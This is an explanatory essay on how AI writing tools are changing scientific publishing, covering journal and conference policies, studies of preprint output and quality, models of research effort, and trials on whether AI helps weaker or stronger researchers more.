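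For two weeks in August 2026, Shah tried asking authors directly. He picked ten papers that TMLR was about to desk-reject and invited their authors to a conversation. One withdrew the paper, one said they were too busy, and one did not turn up. Shah met the other seven and asked about each paper's problem, notation and results, then about technical details.

Only one author could answer every question. Three papers had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. The other three papers each had a single author who could not answer basic questions, and two of these authors seemed to have almost no understanding of their own paper. Two authors who had failed to answer in the meeting later sent written replies, which Pangram scored as 100% AI. The paper whose author answered every question had a major error in a main claim, so TMLR rejected it too, but allowed a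 corrected version.

All ten papers were already heading for rejection, so the result does not show how common such authors are among all TMLR submissions. It does suggest that the editors' first impressions were sound, which matters because TMLR now desk-rejects about 53% of submissions, up from about 6% in 2023. The conversations for eight papers took Shah 20 to 25 hours, according to 机器之心, so the journal could not hold them for every submission.

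A possible replacement is an automated exam. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads a manuscript and writes questions about it, such as why the authors made an unexplained choice or when the method would fail. The study tested 31 researchers, each on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper 90% of the time. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

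The exam tests whether somebody could check the work, which is closer than prose style to what an author's name is supposed to guarantee. It cannot show who did the work, and a knowledgeable author can still invent data. It is also far from ready. 机器之心 reports that the lowest error rate in the study was about 20%, so perhaps one genuine author in five would fail. Some participants complained of rigid marking, and co-authors may be asked about parts that a colleague wrote. The time limit would also put people who write English slowly at a disadvantage.

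arXiv, the server on which researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post preprints, uses a penalty instead. Authors whose paper contains unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. The threshold, arXiv's scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026), is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples are references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year, arXiv will in some cases accept only work that has already passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

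The rule targets carelessness, so a careful author can use AI for the whole paper without breaking it. arXiv normally holds every co-author responsible, which gives them all a reason to read what they sign. The exception is collaborations with thousands of members, which arXiv trusts to find and discipline whoever was at fault. Sigurðsson expects tools for catching papers that break the rule to go out of date quickly as models improve and users adapt. The errors those tools look for will probably become outdated too.

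### What reviewers reward now

TMLR has changed its standards most openly. Its *Acceptance Criteria* say that the evidence has to support the claims, and that some of the journal's readers should find the results interesting and be able to understand them. The editors deliberately avoid the words "novel" and "significant", and they tell reviewers to assume, when in doubt, that a paper is of interest. They already avoided "novel" before the surge in submissions, but the requirement that readers be able to understand the results dates from 28 August 2026. The editors add that a paper written by current AI systems with little or no human involvement is unlikely to meet this requirement.

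A polished manuscript is no longer a sign of training, and manuscripts from which a specialist can work out what the authors did and found have become scarce. Clarity may also lose its value as a signal if models learn to write plainly.

*ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that authors submitting to NeurIPS 2026 choose a contribution type, and that reviewers still judge originality, but against that type. A negative result or research infrastructure can therefore count as original without a new method. A single standard of novelty tends to undervalue such work, which is often laborious and unglamorous. ACL Rolling Review has a similar list of contribution types, which includes data resources and reproduction studies.

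None of this settles how to treat papers that are correct and readable but pointless. The ICLR chairs refer to a post by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models, about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability". The names suggest mass-produced theory and mass-produced studies of models' internal workings, two areas where a model can keep generating small results of little interest. TMLR's generous test of interest does little to keep such papers out, which may be one reason the journal needs its budget. Conferences with limited space have to rely on reviewers' taste to exclude them.

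Conferences are also helping to raise the baseline for correctness. Before its 2027 deadline, ICLR offered all authors a week of free access to a Google AI tool that looks for errors in a draft and keeps its comments private. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues hope the tool will raise the general standard of submissions (*Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, 2026). Among ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% of those with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said they ran new experiments because of it. People who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. Still, once everyone can get such a check for free, reviewers have less reason to forgive a gap in a proof.

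Reviewers' decisions have changed less than the rules. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but it accepted 1,653 more papers. The ICML experiment found no sign that reviewers allowed to use AI preferred different work from those who weren't. The clearest pattern still comes from the workshop, where people had written most of the prose in the papers reviewers liked best.

### Whether the limits hurt newcomers

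ICLR's limit of one paper applies to people when neither they nor any co-author has published at a listed venue. The chairs defend the limit with figures from 2026. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the papers from such teams, and accepted those that reached reviewers at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer. If withdrawn papers count as failures, the acceptance rates were roughly 15% and 30%. A quarter would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections in ICLR's retrospective, so the two counts must use different definitions.

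The chairs acknowledge that many of the papers were excellent, despite these averages. The limit will not affect most newcomers, since about 60% of the papers in this group came from authors who had submitted only one. But it can considerably reduce the others' chances of an acceptance. A newcomer with three equally good papers, each with a 15% chance, would have had a 39% chance of getting at least one accepted, and now has 15%. One acceptance lifts the restriction for the following year, so the limit also makes these newcomers likely to stay restricted for longer.

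Someone with connections can avoid the limit by adding a qualified researcher to the author list. The chairs admit that this encourages "gift authorships", in which people sign papers they did not contribute to, and say they are watching for them. The ACL rule has the same weakness, because a student at a well-known laboratory can easily find somebody to vouch for a paper, while an independent researcher may know nobody to ask. Under both rules, a newcomer's chances depend on connections as well as the quality of the work. TMLR's budget is fairer in this respect, because it gives a newcomer the same allowance as any other author who does no reviewing. A TMLR paper also counts towards qualification at ICLR.

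Submission limits on senior researchers can also hurt junior ones. Shah points out that if a professor reaches 20 papers, a student whose paper would be the twenty-first cannot submit it with the professor's name on it. Rejecting excess papers at random adds to the harm because it can reject more papers than necessary. If two professors have 21 papers each and share one of them, rejecting the shared paper brings both within the limit, but if any other paper is rejected, a second must be rejected too. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes choosing the rejections by optimization and finds in 11 years of ICLR data that this would avoid up to 19% of them.

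The limits also don't change the reasons newcomers submit so many papers. In China, Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, helped launch a "slow research" appeal that asked university teachers not to rely on the number of papers when admitting graduate students. Public opinion turned sharply against it within a month, according to *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026). As long as admissions depend on paper counts, an undergraduate who may send only one paper to ICLR has good reason to send the next one elsewhere.

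## What millions of preprints show about output and quality

Preprint servers hold a record of what each author produces over several years, including papers that no journal accepts. This record can show whether the same researchers are writing more papers or more people are writing them, which submission counts alone cannot show. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 for *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). About 1.2 million came from arXiv and 221,000 from bioRxiv, the main server for biology. The other 676,000 came from the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), which also hosts papers in law and the humanities.

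### How the study identified AI users

Kusumegi and colleagues inferred language model use from papers' abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023 as samples of human writing, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and measured the typical word frequencies in both sets. They used these frequencies to estimate whether a later abstract looked AI-assisted. For example, "underscore" might appear in one in a thousand human abstracts and 30 in a thousand rewritten ones. Finding it once is weak evidence of AI use, but an abstract contains many words, and the evidence adds up.

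An author counted as an adopter after their first preprint that scored above a threshold. The researchers compared the change in adopters' monthly preprint output after adoption with the change among similar authors who had not adopted. For example, if adopters go from 4 preprints a year to 6 while the others go from 4 to 4.4, adopters' output grows by 50% and the others' by 10%, so adoption is associated with a gain of about 36% (1.5/1.1). The comparison covered 168,553 authors from 2022 to mid-2024 and excluded the core AI subfields, where the boom in AI research would have inflated the result.

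| Server | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

Kusumegi and colleagues think the gains are largest for researchers who find writing in English hardest. The pattern fits that view, but names and addresses are a rough guide to a person's first language, and pressure to publish also differs between countries.

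The size of the gains is less certain than the percentages make it seem. Detecting AI use from prose misses authors who edit heavily and cannot identify which co-author used the model. Authors who post more papers are also more likely to be flagged. If each AI-assisted abstract has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, someone who posts five has a 67% chance of being flagged at least once. Comparing authors with their own past removes lasting differences between them, but not the effect of a productive period that would have happened without AI. The researchers concede that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, and they do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

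The studies also measured output by counting documents. A researcher who posts 36% more preprints may have made 36% more discoveries, split the same results into smaller papers, or finished drafts they would previously have abandoned.

### When complex prose stopped being a good sign

To study quality, the researchers needed a measure of the writing and a measure of the work. For the writing they used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

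score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. A text with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word is very hard to read, scoring about 12. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign so that higher scores meant more complex prose. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

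Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This held on all three servers and for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR's 2024 conference, where the researchers could use reviewers' scores instead of waiting for publication. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

Complex prose, like a professional-looking manuscript, used to be a useful sign of a paper's quality because it took training to produce. An editor with fifty manuscripts and one afternoon could learn something from a page of each. A language model can now write such prose about any result, however weak.

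That explains why the signal would vanish, but not why it would reverse. The most likely reason is that complexity now reflects how much of the writing the author delegated to AI. Someone who accepts a model's draft unedited ends up with denser prose than someone who rewrites it, and may have taken as little care over the research. A reviewer who knew which papers were AI-assisted could treat complex prose in those papers as a sign of lower quality. But reviewers usually don't know, and when both kinds of paper are mixed together, the two relationships partly cancel out.

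Publication is a crude measure of quality because the youngest preprints had only weeks to reach a journal, while the oldest had about 18 months. The measure therefore partly reflects how quickly a field publishes. The reversal remained after adjustments for field and month of posting, and the ICLR scores do not have this problem, so the finding is probably sound for models of that period.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation or university, which would cancel the advantage that AI gives to outsiders. Software could instead check other features of a paper, such as whether its results hold up under many alternative analyses. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts automated checks for plagiarism or invented references but objects to using such features to rank papers by scientific value,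 because authors will work on whatever the software rewards and neglect what it cannot detect, such as better theory. AI also makes these features easier to produce, which weakens them as signs of quality, as happened with complex prose. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres, who calculate that an economics paper with about 50 robustness checks would now need roughly 7,000 to give the same protection against false findings.

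### One journal's submissions

Journals, unlike preprint servers, have a record of the editors' decision on every manuscript. In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, who edit the leading management journal Organization Science, analyzed its 6,957 new submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored the abstracts with Pangram.

Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The editors describe this as the rise since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the earlier period includes a year in which ChatGPT was available. If submissions were already growing in 2023, the full rise was larger.

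Submissions with little or no AI-written text in the abstract fell over this period, so those with more of it account for all of the net growth. Some of these papers come from authors who would have submitted anyway and now write with a model, and the counts don't distinguish these papers from ones that exist only because writing became easier.

The editors also report that writing quality fell, based mainly on a Flesch score that was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same score but treated hard prose as a mark of sophistication, whereas Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as bad writing. The score doesn't directly measure sophistication or writing quality. AI-heavy abstracts also contained more jargon, but they had less hedging and passive voice and were more specific. The editors note that nearly everyone who commented on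 their draft asked whether they were really measuring writing quality. It is safer to say that abstracts became harder to read.

Their decision records are stronger evidence. The table covers submissions since ChatGPT's release. An invitation to revise usually comes before acceptance.

| Pangram score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
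| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Submissions fared much worse only when they used AI heavily. The editors doubt that they and their colleagues recognized AI-written text during most of this period, so the decisions probably reflect weaker papers. But the table doesn't establish that AI made the papers weaker. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that authors who rely heavily on AI tend to submit weaker work anyway, though the comparison is imprecise because few authors submit often.

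The preprint figures suggest that AI increased paper output more for teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language than for other teams. At this journal, however, their desk-rejection rate was about 32 percentage points higher than that of other teams after adjustment for AI use and readability, and using AI did not narrow the gap.

The editors also looked at whether pressure to publish played a part. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in a fixed list of journals, which includes Organization Science. Some schools then increased their output in those journals far more than others. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published equally often before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools increased their submissions more, by about 0.1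 a month per school, and all of the difference came from abstracts with an AI score above 15%. A school's reaction to a ranking is only a rough measure of how it rewards staff, but the result fits the health papers, where pressure to publish already existed and AI made it easier to act on.

### Whether science as a whole has changed

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses yearly averages because one journal's submissions may not represent a field, and preprint authors who use AI may not represent their colleagues. The researchers collected the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each measure, they fitted a line to the years up to 2022 and tested whether the slope changed afterwards.

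The clearest changes were in individual words. Of 14,484 common English words, 796 became much more frequent after 2022 and 199 became rarer. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then dropped sharply, probably because the models changed and authors learned to avoid it. The variety of words within a paper showed no statistically significant break in any field, and the density of scientific terms kept rising at about the same pace. Computer science papers were converging on a standard layout before ChatGPT. One common sequence of seven sections appeared in 1% of them in 2015 and 19% in 2025, with no jump after ChatGPT.

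The number of computer science papers from Asia grew by about 1,000 a year before 2023 and by about 4,500 a year afterwards. Growth in North America roughly tripled. The faster growth agrees with the preprint study, and Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to language models.

Their evidence of stability is weaker than the title suggests, because they had only three yearly averages from after 2022. In physics, the variety of words within a paper grew about 4.5 times as fast after 2022 as before, but the change narrowly missed their strict threshold for significance, so they did not count it as a break. They write that topic diversity could still be falling faster than before, though their tests limit how much faster.

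Their measure of topic diversity is also insensitive. They described each paper by how often it uses each scientific term and computed the distance between randomly chosen pairs, where 0 means identical usage and 1 means no terms in common. The average is about 0.98 because two random papers share few terms. If 5% of a field's papers crowded into one narrow subject with an average distance of 0.80, both papers in a random pair would come from that subject once in 400 times, so the overall average would drop by 0.00045. The yearly figures stray from their trend by 0.0003 to 0.0008, so a drop that small would go unnoticed.

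Formulaic papers could even improve these averages, since a typical NHANES paper has the standard sections and many scientific terms. The study therefore shows that the form of scientific papers has changed little so far, but it did not measure what any paper added to its field.

### Novelty in abstracts

Several researchers have tried to measure novelty from text. In *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, Safari and Babaei (2026) analyzed 13,847 articles from 44 journals on how organizations use computing. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. Each article's novelty score was its average distance from the ten most similar articles of the previous two years.

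Before 2023, articles whose first author worked in a country where English is not dominant were somewhat more novel by this measure than other articles. Their lead then shrank by 0.176 standard deviations, about 7 percentile points, leaving the two groups almost level. The shift was similar in size among authors who published both before and after 2022, but it was not statistically significant.

Safari and Babaei standardized the novelty scores within each year, because distances shrink automatically as the number of earlier articles available for comparison grows. The scores therefore only rank articles against others from the same year, and the result cannot show whether novelty fell overall. If every article had become half as novel in 2024, the results would look the same.

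Safari and Babaei did not observe who used a language model either, and the timing is only weak evidence that AI caused the shift. Many articles published in 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed. If ChatGPT were the cause, we might expect a larger shift when the comparison starts in 2024, but the shift is smaller, at 0.137. Changes in topics or in who gets published could also have caused it.

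### Individual success and narrower topics

The best-known warning that AI narrows science concerns its use as a research method, such as a neural network that sorts medical images. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to find papers that used AI this way, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Most of these methods predate chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about researchers who have a model draft their papers.

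Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. That comparison strengthens the finding, but it cannot account for ambition or for working in a laboratory that already has large datasets.

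To measure the range of topics, the researchers placed each paper in a space similar to the one Safari and Babaei used and measured how wide a region a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered a region 4.63% narrower than samples of other papers did. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less in AI research. The researchers found that AI work gathers in areas with plentiful data, which fits the rush towards free health surveys.

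Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science's focus, but they compared AI papers with other papers. AI papers could cluster more tightly than others while science as a whole covered as wide a range of topics as before, particularly when AI papers make up less than 1% of the total.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, also studied AI as a research method and found more positive results. In a sample of over a million publications, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on a measure of creativity that combined novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best on unusual combinations of earlier knowledge. Papers that adapted AI to a specific problem did better at introducing new phrases, which the researchers treat as a sign of new concepts.

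Both findings can be true. If a hundred teams each applied a neural network to a different detail of the same brain scans, every paper would combine things nobody had combined before, but together they would cover very little ground. The creativity score also favours AI papers because it includes citations, and Hao and colleagues found that AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers.

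The preprint study offers some evidence against narrowing among people who write with language models. After adopting them, authors cited 11.9% more books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months more recent and slightly less famous. This counts against the fear that chatbots send everyone to the same few classics, though it doesn't show that authors chose more varied problems.

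### Why cheaper writing can mean less polishing

Better tools can lead researchers to do each study less thoroughly, even if they save time. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, using a mathematical model borrowed from ecology, where it predicts how long an animal should feed in one spot before moving on.

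In the model, a researcher begins each project with a discovery phase, which reveals how valuable the project is. She then drops it or develops it. Development starts with required work, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript. She can then do discretionary work, such as follow-up experiments and deeper analysis, but each extra month of it adds less than the month before. She wants to produce as much scientific value per month as she can over many projects, so she should stop improving a paper once another month would be worth more on the next project.

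As an invented example, suppose a researcher spends eight months on discovery and eight on required work for each paper. Suppose also that one month of discretionary work captures half of a project's potential value, two months capture 2/3, three capture 3/4 and four capture 4/5. She gets the most value per month by stopping after four, which means she finishes a paper every 20 months and captures 80% of its potential value, an average of 4% a month.

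Now a language model cuts the required work from eight months to one. If she still spends four months on improvements, she earns 80% in 13 months, or 6.15% a month. If she stops after three, she earns 75% in 12 months, or 6.25% a month. The fourth month adds five percentage points, which was worthwhile when her time earned 4% a month elsewhere, but it now earns 6.25%. She therefore publishes five slightly less thorough papers in the time she used to need for three, and the total value of her output still rises by more than half.

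The same calculation shows which projects she will bother to publish. The table gives the weakest project worth developing, as a share of a typical project's value:

| What AI speeds up | Weakest project worth publishing | Value captured from a typical project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 80% |
| Required work, from eight months to one | 25% | 75% |
| Discovery, from eight months to one | 92% | 75% |
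| Discretionary work, to twice the speed | 56% | 85% |

When writing takes little time, a researcher finishes and publishes weak results that she would once have abandoned. Faster discovery makes her more selective, because she can quickly find a better project. Duede and colleagues expect researchers to become more selective in some technical fields and less selective in fields that depend on fieldwork, where AI mostly speeds up analyzing and writing up data that researchers already have.

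Papers become more thorough only if AI speeds up the optional work, for example by running analyses that rule out other explanations. In that case, the effect on selectivity depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish.

Duede and colleagues assume that AI is free and makes no mistakes, and that journals and universities do not change their rules. They also assume that a project's value does not depend on how many other people have the same tools. That is unrealistic if the value of a result depends partly on how soon somebody else would have produced it. If all projects lost the same proportion of their value, nothing would change, because the next project would lose as much as the current one. But AI probably reduces the value of easily repeated studies the most, which gives researchers a reason to abandon such studies if employers stop rewarding them.

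The model predicts both the growth in preprints and the weak submissions to Organization Science when writing takes less effort. Both would also appear if more inexperienced people had started submitting papers while everyone else worked as before. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how long researchers spend improving each paper, which none of these studies collected.

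### The floor and the ceiling

The evidence is clearest on how much people can produce. Some of the largest gains in output went to preprint authors who probably find English hardest, and many more people can now submit a manuscript that reads like a professional's. However, the study did not sort authors by research ability, which is different from skill in English.

There is little sign that the research in the weakest papers has improved. Organization Science invited revisions of heavily AI-written submissions about a quarter as often as it did for those with little AI text. This does not prove that the weakest researchers are doing worse, because someone who wrote nothing in 2021 and writes a poor paper in 2026 lowers the average even if nobody's work has deteriorated.

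The data are even less informative about the best work. Journal acceptance doesn't distinguish an adequate paper from one that changes its field. If AI doubled the value of the best 100 papers among 100,000, the averages for vocabulary, topics and readability would hardly move. Ding and colleagues examined the top tenth, but that group is much larger than a field's leading work. Their ranking also relies on citations, and papers written with ChatGPT are too recent to have ten years of them. The preprint data end in June 2024, before models could do much of the reasoning in a research project.

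AI-text detectors cannot show who had the ideas, so a mathematician who gets the central step of a proof from a model and then writes the paper herself counts as a non-user of AI.

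## Whether AI helps weaker or stronger researchers more

Preprint and journal records do not sort researchers by ability, so they cannot show whether AI helps the weakest or the strongest more. For about six months, one study seemed to answer the question. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an American company with over 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for inventing materials. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

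The preprint also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. Toner-Rodgers attributed the gap to differences in judgement. The tool proposed materials, and scientists chose which ones to make and test. The best scientists used their knowledge of the field to pick promising candidates, while the others wasted time on poor ones.

According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited the preprint, two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it. On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that, after an internal review, it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the preprint thanked in a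 footnote, had raised concerns and asked people to stop relying on its findings. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy laws.

The study therefore isn't even weak evidence that AI widens the gap between weaker and stronger researchers, and its collapse doesn't suggest that AI narrows it. The study's explanation is still plausible but needs support from other data.

### Why gaps could close or widen

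AI can close gaps between researchers by supplying skills that weaker ones lack. A biologist who cannot program gets working code, while a colleague who programs well gets roughly what she would have written anyway.

AI can widen the gap between weaker and stronger researchers when its suggestions are unreliable, because users then need to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Suppose a tool proposes 100 compounds, of which 10 work, and a laboratory can test only 20. A chemist who chooses at random finds two working compounds on average, while one who can rule out 50 of the failures without testing them finds four. This advantage shrinks as the tool improves. If 90 of the 100 compounds worked, choosing at random would find 18 on average, and nobody could find more than 20.

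*Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews earlier trials and finds that they fit this division fairly well. Gaps closed when the AI either supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or did something it was reliably good at. Gaps widened, or the AI did harm, when users had to decide what to accept. For example, Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended business advice from an AI and had to judge which advice to follow. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes a similar distinction in programming, where AI evens out differences in skill on narrow tasks but can hurt less skilled users on complex ones.

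The same tool can also close a gap and later widen it. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, showed this with a model in which a job consists of several tasks and each person hands a task to the machine only if the machine does it better. In one version with two tasks, output depends on both skills together:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

In an invented example, research consists of two tasks, analysis and judgement, and an AI tool does only the analysis. A strong researcher has a skill of 9 at both tasks and a weak one has 4 at both.

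| AI's skill at analysis | Weak researcher's output | Strong researcher's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first only the weak researcher uses the tool, and the gap narrows. Once the tool outperforms the strong researcher too, both have the same analysis, which the strong one multiplies by better judgement. By the last row the weak researcher's output has tripled and the strong one's has doubled, but the gap between them is wider than it was without AI. AI has therefore helped the weak researcher more in proportional terms and the strong one more in absolute terms.

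The result also depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. For example, a professor with a judgement of 16 whose analysis skill has slipped to 4 has an output of 8, while a student with a judgement of 4 and an analysis skill of 9 has an output of 6. A tool with an analysis skill of 9 doesn't help the student but raises the professor's output to 12. So a trial that finds a narrowing gap with one year's model is a poor guide to the effect of the next year's model, or to the effect in a field where skills are distributed differently.

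Benzell and Myers assume that people know when the machine is better than they are, which real users often do not.

Most trials before 2025 found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers. *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, by the economist Guy Lichtinger, summarizes the best-known ones. In a study of over 5,000 customer-support agents, the less experienced resolved 30% more issues an hour with an AI assistant, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. ChatGPT improved professionals' writing by 0.45 standard deviations, and those who had started with lower scores gained more. Among management consultants, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%, but on a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were less likely to be right than those without. Benzell and Myers list ten such experiments,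 none of them on scientific research. Seven found narrower gaps, and three, in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, found wider ones.

### Checking published findings

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested AI on a real research task. At seven events in 2024, they assigned 288 people, from master's students to professors, to 103 small teams. Each team received an article from a leading social science journal with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find coding errors and propose two new robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

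The organizers randomly assigned the teams to three conditions. Some worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, the code or the data themselves.

| | Without AI | Assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
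| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams using ChatGPT had no measurable advantage over teams without it, and they found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could change an article's conclusions. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance.

The evidence on skill is limited. AI-assisted teams with more AI experience found errors faster, but the result was only weakly significant, and experience with ChatGPT is not the same as research skill. In discussions the following spring, participants said ChatGPT had encouraged less experienced coders to attempt more, but they already knew the trial's main results, which makes their recollections less reliable.

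The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is now out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that coding agents can reproduce results in that field. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five evaluators reproduced 20 papers with and without an agent running GPT-5.4. All five had a master's degree in data science and experience with this kind of work, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent helps weaker or stronger researchers more.

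### Tests with a top score

Since 31 of the 33 teams without AI reproduced the results, the trial could not have shown AI raising the success rate by more than about six percentage points, however good the assistant was.

A maximum score can distort a comparison between weak and strong participants. Suppose a trial marks work out of 10, and without AI weak participants score 4 and strong ones 9. If AI improves the weak participants' work by three points and the strong participants' work by five, the trial will record the full three-point gain for the weak but only one point for the strong, whose scores can't go above 10. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports that weaker participants gained most from a better model, and gives as one reason that the strongest were already near the top of the scale.

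Trials that score work on a scale with a fixed maximum can be good evidence that AI helps weaker performers, because the maximum does not create gains among them. These trials can still be poor evidence that AI does little for the best performers, whose scores may already be too close to the maximum to show much improvement.

Sorting people by a single test also places some in the bottom group who merely had a bad day and would have improved without help. A control group corrects for this because its low scorers improve too. To detect gains among the strongest participants, a trial needs tasks that even they cannot finish or perfect.

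### Feedback and data analysis

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a critic in a much larger experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. For 15,542 new arXiv preprints, they sent the authors a link to comments that a language model had written on their paper, and for another 15,478 they sent nothing. Over the next month, the authors who received comments posted 12.55% more revised versions, or about 45 per thousand papers compared with 40 in the other group.

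Wang and colleagues found a clear effect only among less established authors. Revisions rose by 20.2% for teams with a lower h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has), 18.9% for teams at an earlier career stage, and 19.9% for papers with no author in a country where English is an official language. The effect on the other group in each comparison was not distinguishable from zero.

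Established researchers can usually ask good colleagues to read a draft, so free comments from a model add less for them. If this explains the difference between the groups, the difference reflects the help they already had and is little evidence about their ability. Posting a new version also doesn't mean that the paper improved, and an email might prompt some people to revise regardless of its content. Finally, a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the two groups differ.

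In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (October 2026) studied the quality of what people make with a current AI agent. Twenty professionals at a large technology company, classed as eight experts and twelve novices by self-rated data science skill, had 30 minutes to use the same coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, as participants were told in the instructions, so they had to construct a substitute measure of departure.

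This can mislead anyone who accepts an agent's first answer. Without guidance, the agent builds the stand-in from certain columns of the data, such as working patterns, and then uses the same columns to predict it. The model scores above 90% because the stand-in was made from its inputs, so the score doesn't show whether it can predict who will leave. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 made this mistake.

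Novices handed in more complete work than experts, by about 15 points out of 100. Experts' work was somewhat more valid, earning 59% of the available marks against 50% for novices, but there were so few participants that this gap could easily be chance. When the researchers asked participants to explain what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, though three experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. Two experts noticed that their model was circular, but no novices did.

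The notebooks of the participants who understood their work best were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the others. Checking takes time, and a half-hour session may exaggerate the trade-off between understanding and completion.

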